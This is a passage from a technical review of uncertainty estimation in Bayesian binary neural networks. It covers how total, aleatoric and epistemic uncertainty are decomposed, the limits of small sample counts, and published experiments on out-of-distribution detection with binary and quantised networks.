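in bits. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and reaches its maximum of log₂ C when all classes are equally likely, which for two classes is 1 bit. For K sampled networks with predictions p_1, …, p_K and average p̄, Katti and colleagues compute

total uncertainty = H(p̄)

aleatoric uncertainty = (1/K) · Σ H(p_k)

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

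Fixing the weights removes all uncertainty about them, so any entropy left in a sampled network's prediction must come from the data. Averaging this entropy over the samples estimates the data uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction is never lower than this average, and the difference between the two is zero when all K predictions are identical and positive otherwise. This difference, called the mutual information score, equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is the number of bits of information the true label would be expected to provide about the weights. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the entropy-based approach as arguably the most common one in machine learning.

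With K = 1, the average is the single prediction, so total and aleatoric uncertainty are equal and the epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a predictor with one distribution as one that "pretends to have precise knowledge" of the probabilities. The zero follows from the definition and is not a finding about single networks. A single network's output entropy can still be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so a detector can use that entropy.

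### Ten networks and two classes

Suppose ten sampled networks classify an image as class 1 or class 2. In case A, all ten give each class a probability of 0.5. In case B, five networks give class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the other five give it 0.01.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged prediction | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
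| Epistemic uncertainty | 0 | 0.92 bits |

The averaged confidence is 0.5 in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. Case A could be a scrawled digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, for which every plausible network gives the two labels roughly equal probability. In case B, the training data are consistent with two incompatible rules, and one correct label would make half of the networks much less plausible.

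Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may not matter for a system that has to answer immediately, but it does for one that can decline to answer, wait, or ask for more data. The source can also matter for OOD detection, but mainly when familiar inputs are often ambiguous. Averaged confidence flags the image in case B, but it flags the one in case A just as strongly. If nearly all the familiar inputs are clear, ranking by averaged confidence may work about as well as ranking by mutual information.

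The variation ratio is a simpler measure of disagreement. Each of the K sampled networks votes for its most probable class, and the variation ratio is 1 − f/K, where f is the number of votes for the most popular class. In case B it is 0.5. Cottart and colleagues use it to decide which examples to label because it needs only the predicted classes and no logarithms.

However, votes do not reflect how confident each network is. If case A is only approximately 50/50, with five networks at 0.51 and five at 0.49, the variation ratio is again 0.5, although the mutual information score is just 0.0003 bits. When five networks give class 1 a probability of 0.99 and five give it 0.60, the vote is unanimous and the variation ratio is 0, but the mutual information score is 0.21 bits. The variation ratio can therefore respond to ambiguity that has little to do with the weights, and it misses disagreement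 that does not change any network's predicted class.

### What a small K leaves out

The number of samples limits both measures. With K = 5, the variation ratio can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and with two classes only the three lowest values are possible. Many inputs then have tied scores, which leaves few distinct detection thresholds. A small sample can also miss disagreement. If each sampled network has a 20% chance of voting for the less popular of two classes, five networks vote unanimously in about a third of draws, and ten networks do so in about a tenth.

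With K sampled networks, the mutual information score can be at most log₂ K. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) explain in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the score equals the average KL divergence from the averaged prediction to the individual ones, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each network contributes 1/K of the average, so its probability for a class can be at most K times the averaged probability, and the logarithm of that ratio is at most log₂ K. With ten classes, the score could in principle reach log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, but five samples cap it at 2.32. With two classes, the ceiling has no effect once K is at least 2.

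A small K also biases the score downwards. The entropy of the averaged prediction is too low on average, because a few samples vary less than the whole posterior, while the average entropy is unbiased for any K. Suppose, as in case B, that half of the posterior probability belongs to networks that predict 99/1 and half to networks that predict 1/99. The expected scores are then as follows.

| Number of samples K | Expected mutual information score (bits) |
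|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 |

When the networks disagree only mildly, the expected score is roughly 1 − 1/K times the exact score, whatever the input. A common factor does not change the ranking of inputs, so this bias alone does little harm to the AUROC. The random scatter around the expected score does more harm. If the posterior is evenly split on an input and K = 5, all five networks come from the same half with probability 1/16, and the score is then 0.

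Wimmer and colleagues discuss the same problem for deep ensembles, which consist of separately trained networks. Training takes so much computation that these ensembles usually have five to ten members, and Wimmer and colleagues expect this to undersample the less probable predictions and distort the epistemic part in particular. In their tests, however, ensembles of different sizes showed fairly similar qualitative behaviour. A Bayesian binary network is easier to sample than an ensemble because each new sample requires another forward pass but no further training. But a larger K only gives a better estimate for the approximate posterior that training produced. If that posterior has saturated, additional samples will repeat the same prediction.

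### Independent weights in wide layers

Sampled networks can be nearly unanimous even when the posterior has not saturated, because random variations in independent weights partly cancel in a sum. As a calculated example, consider one unit with n inputs, each −1 or +1, and independent weights that all have λ = 1 or λ = −1. Suppose every input matches the more probable sign of its weight. Each product of input and weight then has mean 0.76 and variance 0.42, so the sum has mean 0.76n and standard deviation 0.65√n. For 100 inputs these are 76 and 6.5, and for 10,000 inputs they are 7,616 and 65. Any two sampled networks differ in about 21% of these weights, yet the unit returns the same sign in practically all sampled networks.

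A perfect match is an extreme assumption, but in a wide layer a slight match is enough to make nearly all the sampled networks agree on the sign. If 55% of the inputs match, the mean falls to 0.076n and the standard deviation stays the same. About 12% of the sampled networks then give the less common sign with 100 inputs, but only about one in 10,000 do with 1,000 inputs. An unfamiliar image that shares a few features with the training data could therefore get a confident, unanimous answer from a wide layer.

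Width does not have this effect on every input. A random pattern matches about half the weights, with a surplus of matches or mismatches typically of order √n. The mean of the sum is therefore also of order √n and does not outgrow the standard deviation. Under the normal approximation, two sampled versions of the unit give opposite signs for about 30% of random patterns, however wide the layer is. At λ = ±3, the figure is about 4%. Sampled networks may therefore disagree about noise but agree about unfamiliar photographs that partly match what they learned.

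The calculation may not hold in a trained network, where the values of λ vary. In a wide layer, the data may leave more of them close to zero because each weight matters less. Disagreement would persist as n grows if every pair of weight errors had the same positive correlation after multiplication by the inputs, because the standard deviation of the sum would eventually grow in proportion to n, as the mean does. Cottart and colleagues found weaker separation of OOD inputs when they increased the number of inputs to a linear classifier to 25,088, which fits the calculation, though their experiment did not isolate the cause.

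Larger networks do not necessarily disagree more. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained networks of different widths on MNIST and found that the mutual information score fell as the width increased, both for ensembles of ten networks and for Monte Carlo dropout. As they explain, Bayesian theory might suggest the opposite, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways, which should spread out the posterior. They do not know why the score fell. Their networks had full-precision weights and neither method draws every weight independently, so the cancellation described above cannot be assumed to apply to their results.

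### Far from the training data

Bayes' rule raises the probability of weight settings that predict the training labels well, but nothing in it makes those settings disagree on other inputs. Suppose all training images of class 1 are red circles and all those of class 2 are blue squares. Some networks may classify by colour and others by shape, since both rules fit the training data equally well. These networks would disagree about a blue circle, but they would all assign a ripe tomato to class 1 with high confidence because it is both red and round.

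*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) calls it misleading to imply that epistemic uncertainty increases with distance from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. It traces this claim to an influential 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal. Whether sampled networks disagree on an OOD input depends on the prior, the architecture and the posterior approximation.

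The prior determines what happens to weights that the data don't constrain. The Bayesian learning rule returns such a weight to its prior value λ0, which leaves its sign uncertain only if λ0 is near 0. With λ0 = 3 and the same training data, nearly all sampled networks would have the same sign for that weight. The strength of the return also matters. When Cottart and colleagues weakened it in their training rule, BiMU, the AUROC for distinguishing pictures of clothing from scrambled digits fell from 1.00 to 0.94, although results at the weakest setting varied considerably between runs.

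Architecture determines which weights an unfamiliar input reaches. A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image, so training may leave few of them unconstrained. The activation function can also have a large effect. Cottart and colleagues replaced the sign function with one that returns 0 for sums close to zero and 1 for large positive or negative sums. On the same kind of test, this raised BiMU's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.99. BayesBiNN's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.76, but the standard deviations over five runs were 0.19 and 0.17, so that gain is much less certain. The activation function also changes what the network learns, so the gain may not come only from differences between posterior samples.

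Wimmer and colleagues compared a deep ensemble with a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network. They trained both to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested them on random polygons. Uncertainty rose with both methods, but the Laplace approximation assigned almost all of the increase to the epistemic part, while the ensemble raised both the epistemic and aleatoric parts. The Laplace approximation's total uncertainty was also about five times the ensemble's. The way one approximates the posterior can therefore affect whether uncertainty about the same unfamiliar shapes is attributed to ignorance or noise. A detector that uses only the mutual information score would discard part of the ensemble's signal.

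### Criticisms of the decomposition

Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Statisticians often represent complete ignorance about the probability of class 1 by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The decomposition then gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the probability is believed to be either 0 or 1, with equal chance, although that belief rules out every value in between.

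They accept that the numbers are mathematically correct. If the only possibilities are two opposite certainties, one label shows which is right, whereas under complete ignorance one label narrows the possibilities only a little. The score measures how much the next label would teach, which can be small even when much is left to learn. This is a serious objection to reading the score as an amount of ignorance, but a weaker one to using it for OOD detection, because a detector only has to rank inputs and 0.28 bits is still well above the score of an input on which the networks agree.

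Another objection is that mutual information can give equal disagreements unequal scores. If two networks assign class 1 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.03 bits. For probabilities of 0.01 and 0.21, which are equally far apart, it is 0.09 bits. Wimmer and colleagues regard this kind of dependence on where the probabilities lie as a defect, but Bickford Smith and colleagues offer a way to justify it. They define uncertainty as the expected loss after making the best possible decision, so the right measure depends on the loss. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, the measure is entropy, and a change from 0.01 to 0.21 matters more than one from 0.4 to 0.6. With squared error, the measure is variance, and both pairs receive an epistemic score of 0.01.

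On this view, the choice of uncertainty measure follows from the losses that a device's designer must assign to different errors. If every wrong class has a loss of one and the right class has a loss of zero, the expected loss is one minus the averaged confidence. The confidence score is therefore the appropriate measure of total uncertainty for a device that must always answer. Missed alarms and false alarms usually have different losses, which entropy does not take into account.

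The aleatoric part averages over networks that may all be wrong, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise in the data. In case B it is 0.08 bits, but both labels could still be equally likely. When Wimmer and colleagues increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available examples, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three out of four cases, although the images were no less noisy. They conclude that ignorance contaminates the estimate and that adding the two parts may not be justified. The true noise also depends on what the device can measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely once a second feature is available.

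Bickford Smith and colleagues also dispute that the mutual information score measures reducible uncertainty, which is the amount by which the entropy of the prediction would fall if the model had unlimited further data. The score only estimates this from the model's current beliefs, and it can be far off. Suppose half of the sampled networks give class 1 a probability of 0.5 and half give it 0.99. The total uncertainty is 0.82 bits and the score is 0.28. If further data favour 0.99, the total falls by 0.74 bits, but if they favour 0.5, it rises by 0.18. The score is the average of these two changes, counting the rise as a negative reduction, and it is not close to either. If both groups of networks are wrong, the change could be different from both.

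Despite their criticism, they point out that the score can still guide the choice of new training data, because it approximates how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. This estimate covers only the next label, and because not every parameter matters for every prediction, choosing data this way may not be the best way to improve predictions.

Alternatives include measures based on variance and on sets of probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe one that subtracts the lowest entropy in a range of possible predictions from the highest. Complete ignorance about two classes then gets the maximum of 1 bit, as Wimmer and colleagues would want. However, the measure does not account for how many networks support each prediction. If nine of ten sampled networks give class 1 a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.5, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.99 and the measure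 is 0.92 bits, while the mutual information is only 0.15 bits. A single outlying network can therefore set off an alarm, and the sample is more likely to include one as K grows.

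## Experiments on binary networks trained once

The most direct way to study sampled binary networks is to train a distribution over them in software, on one fixed dataset, and examine its predictions. Most researchers who have done this measured accuracy. Few tested unfamiliar inputs, and those who did reported plots or average scores instead of an AUROC.

### BayesBiNN on toy problems and photographs

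Meng and colleagues examined BayesBiNN's uncertainty on two toy problems. The first, "two moons", has two classes of points that form interlocking crescents in a plane. They generated 100 points per class, trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and plotted the predicted class probability across the plane. A network trained with the straight-through estimator gave confident predictions nearly everywhere. The averaged predictions of 10 networks sampled from BayesBiNN became less certain away from the data.

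The most probable BayesBiNN network fitted the points slightly worse than the straight-through network, but it too was less overconfident where there were no data. It involves no sampling, so part of the improvement must come from the training rule rather than from disagreement among samples.

The second problem is regression on the Snelson dataset, with 200 points and one input. The average of 10 sampled networks gave a much smoother curve than the straight-through network, and the uncertainty was lower where points were plentiful and had little noise. However, averaging ten different curves usually gives a smoother one, so the average of ten separately trained straight-through networks would have been a fairer comparison.

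The starting values may also affect the uncertainty in the regression plot. Each λ again started at +10 or −10, and the step size fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ over 5,000 passes through the data. If each pass was a single training step, a λ that started at 10 and received no gradient would still be about 8 at the end, and the sign of its weight would almost never vary between samples. With ten steps per pass, it would end at about 1.4. The plotted uncertainty therefore depends partly on batch size and training time.

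For the image benchmarks, Meng and colleagues used a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with binary weights and ReLU activations. The test accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through estimator | 98.85% | 93.55% | 72.89% |
| Bop | 98.47% | 93.00% | 69.58% |
| BayesBiNN, most probable network | 98.86% | 93.72% | 73.68% |
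| BayesBiNN, average of sampled networks | 98.86% | 93.72% | 73.65% |
| Full precision | 99.01% | 93.90% | 74.83% |

On CIFAR-100, BayesBiNN closed about 40% of the gap between the straight-through estimator and full precision. Its 0.79-point lead over the estimator is large compared with the standard deviations between runs, which are 0.31 and 0.21. On CIFAR-10 the lead is about one standard deviation, and on MNIST there is practically none.

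These results support using BayesBiNN to train a single binary network. They don't show how good its uncertainty estimates are, because Meng and colleagues did not test the image networks on OOD data. For fixed datasets, the only evidence about its uncertainty comes from the toy plots.

### Sampled ensembles and selective prediction

Sampling clearly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Peters and Welling's 2018 experiments, which also used binary activations. The most probable network reached 88.61%, and combining 2, 5 and 16 sampled networks raised this to 89.51%, 90.66% and 91.22%. A full-precision network reached 92.36%, so sixteen samples closed about 70% of the gap. On MNIST the gain was small, from 99.00% to 99.15%, and a single network trained with the straight-through estimator reached 99.17%.

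Peters and Welling's less extreme starting values probably explain much of the contrast with BayesBiNN. These values came from a pre-trained full-precision network, and replacing them with random ones reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.61% to 75.07%.

Peters and Welling wanted a single best network, so they replaced the KL term with a small penalty on the variance of each weight. The sampled networks differed only because training had not removed all of that variance. The remaining spread is therefore not a posterior in the strict sense.

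Peters and Welling also tested selective prediction, in which a classifier answers only when it is sufficiently certain. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong. If it declines to classify the 200 images it is least certain about, and 70 of its errors are among them, its error rate on the rest is 30 in 800, or 3.75%, instead of 10%. Peters and Welling sorted the CIFAR-10 test images from most to least certain and plotted the error rate as they included more of the images.

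They sorted by softmax confidence for single networks, and by how much the top class's probability varied across the sampled networks for ensembles. They write that the plot "suggests" that this variance is a better guide to certainty, and that it improves as the ensemble grows.

The plot does not show how much disagreement itself helps. The 16-network ensemble misclassifies 8.8% of all images and the most probable network 11.4%, so the ensemble has an advantage before any predictions are withheld. Peters and Welling also changed both the score and the number of networks. A curve for the ensemble's averaged confidence would have shown whether disagreement adds any benefit beyond averaging. Every test image belonged to one of the ten training classes, so the experiment measured error detection, not OOD detection.

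### Bayesian BinaryConnect

Saito, Ando and Asai (2024), in *Extending Binary Neural Networks to Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested their networks on unfamiliar images. They started from BinaryConnect, a 2015 method that trains networks with binary weights and full-precision activations, and made the weights random. They stored the probability θ that each weight is +1 and included a KL term with a prior probability of one half.

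Saito and colleagues define the derivative of the drawn weight with respect to θ as 2θ(1 − θ), although the mean weight is 2θ − 1, whose derivative is always 2. Their value is a quarter of the true one at θ = 0.5 and about a hundredth of it at θ = 0.99. The data therefore mostly change weights with probabilities near one half and hardly affect nearly certain ones. They chose this form to keep the probabilities from settling at one half, since they regard completely random weights as a source of noise. The KL term pushes the probabilities towards one half. How much the sampled networks differ depends on the balance between these two effects, which Bayes' rule does not determine.

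They compared the method with three full-precision alternatives: an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, and Bayes by Backprop, which gives each weight a normal distribution. Each Bayesian prediction was the average of 10 samples. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction, averaged over a test set. Entropy is in nats (natural logarithms), so the maximum for ten classes is 2.30.

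For a small network trained on MNIST, all four methods were about 98.4% to 98.5% accurate. The binary method's average entropy was 0.11 on digits and 1.09 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, compared with 0.02 and 0.20 for the ordinary network. The experiment with a larger network, ResNet-18, used CIFAR-10 for training and photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar images.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Average entropy on CIFAR-10 | Average entropy on house numbers | Expected calibration error |
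|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.39% | 0.15 | 0.56 | 5.5% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 89.69% | 0.42 | 1.50 | 1.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.04% | 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.5% |
| Binary method | 88.72% | 0.88 | 2.00 | 8.9% |

The binary method had the highest average entropy on house numbers, but also the highest on familiar photographs. Its two averages differed by 1.12 nats, close to the differences of 1.08 for Bayes by Backprop and 1.16 for dropout. These figures are not evidence that binary weights improve detection on this pair of datasets.

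The binary network was underconfident on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 0.89, but its average entropy of 0.88 nats over ten classes means that its average confidence was at most 0.82. Saito and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to the limited expressiveness of binary weights. They conclude that their method currently fails to capture uncertainty effectively in larger networks.

The same average entropies can give different AUROCs. If every familiar image had an entropy of 0.88 and every house number 2.00, the AUROC would be 1.0. If instead 40% of familiar images and 91% of house numbers had an entropy of 2.2 and all the others had 0, the averages would be the same, but the AUROC would be only about 0.75. Saito and colleagues also plot histograms of the entropies, which overlap somewhat on CIFAR-10, but they do not measure the overlap.

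The method stores half as many numbers as Bayes by Backprop, but Saito and colleagues acknowledge that it saves no memory compared with dropout or an ordinary network. Any further saving would come from the arithmetic, because multiplying by a sign requires only addition or subtraction. On MNIST, reducing the activations to 8 bits hardly affected accuracy, but reducing them to 7 bits or fewer caused a significant drop. Saito and colleagues left the hardware implementation to future work.

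### Sampling without independent weights

More recent software experiments have used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples without first fitting a distribution that treats the weights as independent. The program starts from one binary network and repeatedly proposes to flip some of its weights. It accepts or rejects each proposal so that, over a long enough run, it visits each network in proportion to its posterior probability. The samples can therefore reflect correlations between weights that a mean-field posterior leaves out.

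*A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022) introduced a sampler that uses the gradient to decide which weights to flip and can flip many at once. The paper tested it on binary networks with 500 hidden units, using four regression datasets from the UCI repository. The sampler had clearly better training likelihood and test error than the alternatives, except for test error on COMPAS. The paper tentatively attributes this exception to overfitting, as COMPAS has only 4,900 training examples.

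*Entropy-Guided Sampling of Flat Modes in Discrete Spaces* (2025) used the same design but steered the samplers towards regions where many neighbouring networks also fit well. The steered samplers had lower test error than the same samplers without steering on all four datasets, although an older sampler still had the lower error on COMPAS.

In that experiment, the log-probability of a network is the negative of its summed squared error, up to a constant. This assumes that the noise has a variance of one half on every dataset. The assumption affects how widely the samples spread, so even accurate samples from this posterior may not give well-calibrated uncertainty.

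A chain can also stay near one solution and never find another that fits equally well. In the earlier example, two weights have a loss of 5 when their signs differ. To get from (+1, +1) to (−1, −1), a sampler that flips one weight at a time has to pass through a state that is exp(−5), or about 0.7%, as probable as either solution.

*Slithering Through Gaps* (Mohanty and Zhang, 2026) addresses this with a sampler called HiSS. It adds random noise to every weight, draws new signs that favour values close to the noisy ones, and compares the posterior probability of the new network with that of the old. It then refines the result with a gradient-based sampler. In the two-weight example, HiSS can propose both flips together, and it always accepts them because the two solutions are equally probable. But it draws the new signs independently, so a jump that needs hundreds of particular weights to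 flip together remains very unlikely. The paper reports that HiSS outperforms many popular alternatives on several tasks, including binary Bayesian networks.

These experiments evaluate the quality of sampling and prediction, not the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They also use much smaller networks than the image benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the methods would be practical for convolutional networks with millions of weights.

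### The missing comparisons

A Bayesian binary network has three obvious alternatives: a single binary network with a confidence threshold, an ensemble of separately trained binary networks, and a full-precision Bayesian network. No software study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare it with all three on an OOD benchmark. Empty cells in the following table mark quantities that were not reported or alternatives that no experiment covers.

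| Experiment or rival | Dataset | OOD set | Score | K | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesBiNN, toy problems | Two moons, Snelson | | Plots only | 10 | |
| BayesBiNN, images | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | | | | |
| Peters and Welling, ensembles | CIFAR-10 | | Variance of top-class probability, for errors | 2, 5, 16 | |
| Peters and Welling, single network | CIFAR-10 | | Softmax confidence, for errors | 1 | |
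| Saito and colleagues | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Average entropy | 10 | |
| Saito and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Average entropy | 10 | |
| Markov chain samplers | UCI regression sets | | | | |
| Separately trained binary networks | | | | | |

Some relevant results come from other kinds of experiment. Cottart and colleagues measured AUROC for BayesBiNN on data streams. Katti and colleagues tested a simulated chip trained on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data.

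Saito and colleagues compare their Bayesian binary network with an ordinary network that has full-precision weights, so the two differ in both weight precision and training method. Binary weights alone could raise the entropy on house numbers by making the network less accurate and less confident in general. One cannot tell whether the Bayesian treatment helps without running a single non-Bayesian binary network on the same OOD test.

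The lack of an ensemble baseline matters especially when comparing memory use. At 32 bits per λ, a mean-field posterior takes as much space as 32 separately trained binary networks. Those networks would take longer to train, but they could converge to different solutions, which a mean-field posterior cannot represent properly. Running ten of them takes as many forward passes as running ten posterior samples, and needs no random numbers. If the ensemble detected OOD inputs as well or better, the Bayesian network's main remaining advantages would be shorter training and unlimited new samples.

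Saito and colleagues provide the only direct comparison with any of the alternatives, in this case a full-precision Bayesian network. Their results show how much binary weights reduce accuracy and worsen calibration on CIFAR-10, but they do not report AUROC, so the comparison does not show how binary weights affect detection.

Results from full-precision networks vary, so they cannot fill the gaps. *Sequential Bayesian Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.848 for a single network, 0.841 for a Bayesian network and 0.878 for an ensemble of three, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. By contrast, *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) reports that Bayesian scores outperformed the corresponding deterministic ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with at most 5,000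 training images. The study compared five Bayesian scores with four deterministic ones, and a similar design would suit binary networks.

More accurate inference might not make OOD detection reliable either. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible, and found that common architectures gave uncertainties unsuited to OOD detection. Finite networks sampled with a Markov chain method gave consistent results. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) traces the problem to the prior over functions, which the architecture and the prior over weights determine. If the same holds for binary weights, a sampler could reproduce the posterior faithfully and still give networks that agree on unfamiliar images.

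## Experiments on Bayesian networks with higher-precision weights

Researchers have tested uncertainty scores much more thoroughly on Bayesian networks with real-valued weights than on binary ones. Many of these networks give each weight a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, while others are ensembles or use dropout. The results are relevant to binary networks because the scores are the same. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the total, aleatoric and epistemic scores depend only on the sampled predictions, regardless of how a model generates them. Results that follow from the arithmetic of K predictions therefore also hold for one-bit weights, but those that depend on the shape of a trained posterior may not.

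### Rounding to a few bits

In *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined how few bits a Bayesian network with normally distributed weights can use. (The Q stands for "quantised", meaning rounded to a small set of values.) They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with artificial ones that each resemble two digits. They used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs and drew 100 samples for each prediction.

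The experiments reduced precision at two points, separately and together. Rounding the stored parameters (the mean and standard deviation of each weight) saves memory but leaves the arithmetic at full precision. Rounding the sampled weights can reduce the compute needed for arithmetic but saves no storage. Rounding both provides both benefits. The activations stayed at full precision throughout.

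| Values rounded | Bits | Accuracy on digits | AUROC, clothing against digits | AUROC, ambiguous against ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 97.55% | 0.847 | 0.970 |
| Parameters | 4 | 97.39% | 0.846 | 0.965 |
| Parameters | 3 | 96.51% | 0.931 | 0.941 |
| Parameters | 2 | 10.61% | | |
| Samples | 4 | 97.66% | 0.754 | 0.962 |
| Samples | 3 | 97.26% | 0.779 | 0.959 |
| Samples | 2 | 96.35% | 0.599 | 0.947 |
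| Both | 4 | 97.34% | 0.864 | 0.962 |
| Both | 3 | 96.80% | 0.747 | 0.949 |
| Both | 2 | 10.45% | | |

When parameters were rounded to three bits instead of four, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but clothing and ambiguous digits started to mix in plots of the two uncertainties. The AUROC for clothing nevertheless rose to 0.931. At two bits, the predictions were no better than random guessing, so the table omits the AUROCs. The paper gives one value per setting and no range, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

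Bayesian networks can work with one-bit weights, even though networks with normally distributed weights collapse at two bits, because a real-valued parameter, λ, sets the odds of each binary value. Suppose a normally distributed weight has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. Rounding its samples to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1 turns about 98% of them into 0, which removes most of the mean and changes the spread. A binary weight with mean 0.3 has λ = 0.31 and is +1 in 65% of samples. Because λ is not rounded, the average over many samples is still 0.3. The disadvantage is that the mean also fixes the standard deviation, at 0.95 in this case, so a binary weight can be certain only at −1 or +1.

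Rounding only the samples comes closest to the binary case, since the parameters stay precise. With two-bit samples, the network stayed accurate, but its AUROC for detecting clothing fell from 0.847 to 0.599. This shows that a network with coarse samples can classify well but detect out-of-distribution inputs poorly. It does not predict how binary weights will behave, because their distribution has a different shape and they are trained by a different rule. The collapse with rounded parameters is more relevant to hardware that can store only a few levels of λ.

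Earlier studies found less damage. According to Borras and colleagues, Subedar and colleagues in 2021 rounded the weight means of a trained network to eight bits and the standard deviations to as little as one, without much effect on accuracy or calibration. The spread of a weight apparently needs less precision than its mean. This does not help in a binary network, because λ determines both.

Two four-bit parameters take eight bits per weight, a quarter of the space of a 32-bit λ. A Bayesian binary network therefore needs less memory than a Bayesian network with four-bit parameters only if its λ is stored in fewer than eight bits, although its arithmetic is still simpler.

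### Disagreement in larger networks

The effect of network size is harder to predict. Fellaji and Pennerath start from three expectations: epistemic uncertainty should fall with more training data, rise with more parameters, and be higher on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. On MNIST, wider networks had lower mutual information scores, contrary to the second expectation. On CIFAR-10, all three expectations failed in some settings.

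Fellaji and Pennerath varied the width of networks with two hidden layers and the number of training images. Large networks trained on few images had low epistemic uncertainty scores, although they should have had the highest. Fellaji and Pennerath call this the "epistemic uncertainty hole". Adding images could at first raise the score. The score of an ensemble of ten convolutional networks also rose up to about a thousand training images.

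This affected OOD detection. When house numbers were the unfamiliar images, the AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on few images, meaning that the familiar photographs tended to score higher than the house numbers. It also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on many images, which the researchers could not explain. Large networks trained on many images detected house numbers well.

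More parameters do not necessarily bring more disagreement between predictions, because different weights can compute the same function. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) notes that large networks have many such redundant settings. Binary networks have them too, since some sign flips leave a hidden unit's contribution unchanged. A wide posterior over signs may therefore not produce varied predictions.

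In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) suggests that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal units. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles, whose members agree more as each one averages over more models. He tested this explicitly by combining 24 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about images of house numbers, and the AUROC for detecting them slowly fell. As networks trained on MNIST were made wider, the mutual information score also fell, but the AUROC against images of clothing improved slightly, so low scores need not mean poor ranking. Kirsch accepts that other mechanisms could explain the effect of width.

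Christensen and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks with 4 to 41 million parameters. They trained the networks on some classes of CIFAR-10 or MNIST and used the last three classes as OOD inputs. As the networks grew, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both fell, while accuracy and OOD detection improved. The epistemic share of total uncertainty dropped to about 20% in the largest networks, and the aleatoric score often detected OOD inputs better than the epistemic score.

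Part of the drop comes from using few samples. Suppose five sampled networks classify an image into one of two classes. Four are certain of class 1, and the fifth gives class 2 a probability of 0.1. The averaged prediction gives class 2 a probability of 0.02, so the total uncertainty is 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 are aleatoric and 0.05 epistemic. No other set of five predictions with the same total has a larger epistemic part. With unlimited samples, 2% of the networks could be certain of class 2 and the rest of class 1, which would make all 0.14 bits epistemic.

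Christensen and colleagues show that this restriction applies only up to an average entropy of 1/K bits for K samples, which is 0.2 bits for five samples and 0.02 for fifty. They prove the exact boundary for two classes and support it with simulations for more than two. The same boundary applies to a Bayesian binary network. A small epistemic score on a confident prediction may therefore be due as much to a small K as to a well-determined answer. In their ensembles, more samples improved detection with both scores.

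They also use a jackknife correction, which estimates the score for an unlimited K by leaving out one prediction at a time and needs no further forward passes:

corrected score = K · H(p̄) − ((K − 1)/K) · Σ H(p̄ without p_k) − aleatoric part

The correction suits averages better than single inputs. Suppose half of the posterior gives two classes probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the other half reverses them. Two samples then give a corrected score of 0 bits when they agree and 1.84 bits when they disagree. The average is exactly right at 0.92 bits, but the true score for a single input with two classes can't exceed 1 bit.

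### Mutual information, entropy and logits

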